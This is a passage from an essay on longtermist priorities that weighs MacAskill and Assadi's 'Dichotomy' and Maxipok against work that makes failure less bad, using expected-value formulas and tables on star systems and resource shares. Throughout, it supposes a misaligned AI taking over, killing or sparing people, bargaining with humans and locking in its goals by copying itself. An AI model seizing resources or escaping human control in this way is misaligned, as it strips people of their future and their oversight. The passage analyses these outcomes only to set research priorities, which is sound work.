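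The fact that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless doesn't support the claim. Almost no arrangement of matter is a working car either, yet General Motors reliably makes working cars. The relevant question is how civilisations are likely to use their resources, and at least some of them will be trying to do something good.

Evidence from human experience is mixed on whether the best experiences are far better than ordinary good ones. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments of bliss that came with his epilepsy. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived strength of light or sound rises only with the logarithm of its physical strength, and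 pleasant feelings may follow the same pattern.

MacAskill and Assadi also describe a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of one's life, and three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years of nothing good or bad. Three days is about 1/1,200 of ten years, so anyone who prefers the ten years doesn't think the best possible experience is over a thousand times as good as the best they have known. But human preferences are a weak guide here. Natural selection favored a capacity for terrible pain more than one for equally intense joy, because people can lose their lives in minutes but can't gain anything comparable as quickly. Other minds might be capable of much greater joy. MacAskill and Assadi therefore leave the question open.

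This is the strongest argument that partial gains matter little. If valorium is a thousand times as good as ordinary happiness, people who live ordinary happy lives on a tenth of all resources produce at most a ten-thousandth of the value of the best future. If they used their tenth to make valorium instead, they would produce about a tenth of that value. The value of what people keep after a takeover would therefore depend on both how much they keep and what they do with it.

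### Dividing the future among many groups

The example of the tenth raises a more general problem for Dichotomy, which is that different groups may control different parts of the universe. MacAskill and Assadi think whoever holds a star system could plausibly defend it against a much richer attacker, because the distances are enormous. The first division of space could then last indefinitely. If groups that make valorium hold 30% of the resources, the future achieves at least 30% of its possible value, and the same is true of any other percentage. People could also divide their own resources between good causes and selfish ones.

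A bargain between people and a misaligned AI could have the same effect, making the future partly good because people would hold part of it. MacAskill and Assadi argue that even slightly increasing the share held by groups with better values would improve the long-term future. However, the future's total value could still be negative if other groups use their share to create suffering.

One reader thought that dividing resources among very many groups would support Dichotomy. Some territories would go well and others badly, but these differences would average out, so nearly all surviving futures would have about the same total value. The best option would then be to prevent extinction before the division.

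This is partly right. Suppose that each of 100 equal territories has an independent 50% chance of making valorium. The share that does will usually be within about 5 percentage points of 50%. With 10,000 territories, it will usually be within half a point, so the total becomes very predictable. But if better values at the time of the division raise every territory's chance to 51%, the expected share rises by one point however many territories there are. Averaging removes the effect of local luck but not of a cause common to all the territories, and the values of the first powerful AIs could be such a cause.

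### A weaker version of Dichotomy

Cotton-Barratt considers the strong version of Dichotomy implausible but has sympathy for a weaker one about lock-ins, in which civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. The weaker version claims that most lock-ins that predictably move the future away from the best outcomes leave it with less than 10% of the value it would otherwise have had. He doesn't think all of them do, since people could split the universe equally with a worthless civilisation. But if most do, then most harmful lock-ins are existential catastrophes, and preventing such catastrophes would be good advice in many cases.

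The weaker version doesn't justify ignoring partial gains, because an outcome worth less than 10% of the full value can still be worth something. In a hard world with a 5% chance of full success, safety work that raised every failure from worthless to 5% of the full value would gain 4.75% of that value in expectation. That is nearly as much as the 5% gained by doubling the chance of success, even though every failure would still be below the 10% line. The usual definition of an existential catastrophe groups together outcomes that can differ greatly in value.

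### Being unsure whether Dichotomy is true

Someone who gives Dichotomy a 50% chance, and otherwise expects futures to vary smoothly, puts half their probability on the two peaks and spreads the other half over everything in between, so the peaks are not separate. MacAskill and Assadi point out that the intermediate futures might still be negligible in an expected-value calculation if the best futures would be far more valuable under Dichotomy than otherwise.

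This could happen with extremity of the best, because a view on which valorium is a thousand times better than ordinary goods may also imply that there is much more to gain. But by the same reasoning, we should also give some credence to views on which valorium is 100,000 times better, ten million times better, and so on. If each view in this series is only ten times less likely than the one before, each contributes ten times more to the expected value, and the total has no limit. The most extreme views would then determine the result, even though hardly anyone believes them. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a sign that the method gives too much weight to extreme views.

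### Whether smaller changes would last

Another argument for Maxipok, which doesn't need Dichotomy, is that only extinction may have permanent effects, while dictatorships, wars and changes in values all fade over time. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would support a different rule: maximise the chance that civilisation descended from humans survives in some form. That rule gives no reason to work on alignment, because AIs that killed everyone could carry on such a civilisation.

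They also think that some form of permanent lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. AIs could enforce a constitution indefinitely by keeping copies of themselves and checking that their goals hadn't changed. A dictator might also use ten years in office to gain another 20, and then use advanced AI to stay in power forever. One reader doubted that an AI's goals would stay fixed, because new evidence could change the concepts it uses to understand them.

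Partial gains need to last to have much effect on the long-term future. If an AI spares people but later reverses that decision, they gain some years but no lasting share of the universe. If it grants them a star system and they can defend it, the gain could last as long as the star. An agreement that people can enforce is therefore worth much more in the long run than the AI's goodwill at the time of the takeover.

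### Adding the value that remains after failure

MacAskill and Assadi's formula measures everything relative to a guaranteed catastrophe, so it has no term for work that makes a catastrophe less bad. We can add one. Let L be the expected value of the future if an existential catastrophe happens. The total impact of an action is then

(Px − Pb) × (Kb − Lb) + Px × (Kx − Kb) + (1 − Px) × (Lx − Lb)

The new last term is the chance of failure multiplied by the gain from making failure less bad. The first term also changes, because preventing a catastrophe gains only the difference between the value of success and the value people would have kept despite the catastrophe.

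In a hard world where P is 0.05, K is 1 and L is 0, raising the chance of success by half a percentage point gains 0.005. Making every failure preserve 1% of the full value gains 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.0095, nearly twice as much. The table compares both changes with making every success 1% better, for three chances of success.

| Chance of success | Half a point more success | Every success 1% better | Every failure keeps 1% of full value |
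|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.0095 |
| 50% | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 95% | 0.005 | 0.0095 | 0.0005 |

In a hard world, improving failures can therefore do more for the long-term future than making success more likely. The two break even there when failures improve by about half of one percent of the full value. If failures were as bad as success is good (L = −1), raising the chance of success by half a percentage point would be worth 0.01 of the full value.

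In *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures*, OscarD (2024) similarly ties people's priorities to the futures they expect. Someone who thinks terrible futures are fairly likely should try to prevent them or make them less bad, while someone who thinks good futures vary enormously in value should try to secure the best ones. Preventing extinction comes first if extinction is likely and the worst and best futures are both nearly impossible.

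In the comments, Vasco Grilo argued that work to prevent extinction mostly moves probability to worlds that are only slightly better than extinction. He compared this to a pen missing from a desk, which is much more likely to be elsewhere in the house than on Mars. OscarD replied that if people prevent an extinction, we should by default spread its probability over all the other futures. For alignment, Grilo's view seems more plausible the harder the problem is, because when people are far short of full alignment, a little more work seems more likely to change the kind of failure than to produce complete success. But if Dichotomy is true, there may be hardly any slightly better failures to move to.

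The result for the hard world also depends on whether anything like 1% of the full value could survive a failure. Greenblatt estimated that keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's eventual resources. If value is proportional to resources and people keep a billionth of them after every failure, the gain in the hard world is just under a billionth of the full value. Raising the chance of success by a ten-millionth of a percentage point would do about as much good. In that case, the objection from the long-term future succeeds, even though partial alignment would have saved billions of lives.

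### What one star system is worth

A partly aligned AI might spare everyone and permanently leave them the Sun and its planets, but take the other reachable star systems. The Sun's whole output, shared among eight billion people, would give each of them over two thousand times as much power as all of humanity uses today. Disease, poverty and ageing might all end. But people would keep only about one part in 10^22 of what they could have reached.

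*Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* compares an objective that counts only people alive today with one that counts current and future people together. Both equal 1 if there is no catastrophe and 0 if everyone dies soon. In the star-system case, the first objective stays at 1 because nobody has died. The second falls to roughly 10^−22 if future population would have been proportional to the number of star systems.

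Many people hold a view between these two. They care about future people but doubt that doubling the resources would always make the future twice as good. The table shows how much of the full value one star system preserves under different assumptions. Under the square-root assumption, four times the resources are worth twice as much.

| How value grows with resources | Share of the full value that one star system preserves |
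|---|---|
| In proportion | 10^−22 |
| As the square root | 10^−11 |
| As the tenth root | 0.6% |
| As the hundredth root | 60% |
| Towards a limit, with half of it reached at a hundredth of a star system | 99% |

One star system could preserve most of the future's value only if value levels off extremely quickly as the number of people grows. Beckstead identifies the opposite assumption, that value rises roughly in proportion to the number of people, as one of the premises behind the overwhelming importance of the long-term future. Someone who accepts that premise should think that losing the other star systems would lose almost all the value, while rejecting it leaves room to think that a single system would preserve nearly all of it.

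Counting only present people doesn't settle the question either. Bostrom points out that people who became software minds could live as long as their resources lasted, so they could have life in proportion to the resources they held. If they valued each extra year equally, one star system would give them a tiny part of the value they could have had. It would give them nearly all of that value only if extra years or resources became much less valuable once they had a great deal of both.

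These views lead to different choices in the hard world. Suppose half of all failures already leave people one star system, and a project could raise that share to 60%. If value levels off quickly enough for one star system to preserve 99% of it, the project adds about 0.094 in expected value. Raising the chance of success by half a percentage point adds about 0.0025, because half of all failures already preserve nearly all the value. If value is proportional to resources, the project adds about 10^−23, while the half-point increase still adds 0.005. The two kinds of work are about equally good if one star system preserves roughly 5% of the full value.

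Someone unsure which view is right has to compare values across them, and MacAskill and Assadi describe several ways to do this. One way is to assume that the best possible future is equally valuable on every view. With a 10% credence in the view on which value levels off and 90% in the proportional view, the project to improve failures is then worth about 0.0094, and half a point more success about 0.0047. Another way is to assume that the views agree about some small everyday loss, such as a stubbed toe. Vastly more is then at stake in space on the proportional view, so even a small credence in it would favour the extra half point of success. MacAskill and Assadi don't think we should be confident in any one method, and the second risks letting the most extreme view determine every result.

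Groups with different values face a similar problem. Tremlett (2025), in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, suggests asking whether any work to make the future better has as much moral support as work to prevent extinction. A critic of MacAskill and Assadi expected rival governments to agree more easily on not ending the world than on which values should last. Work that makes an AI less likely to kill people after a takeover could have similarly wide support. People who count only those alive today would value it highly, and those who care mostly about distant galaxies would have little reason to object unless it took effort away from full alignment.
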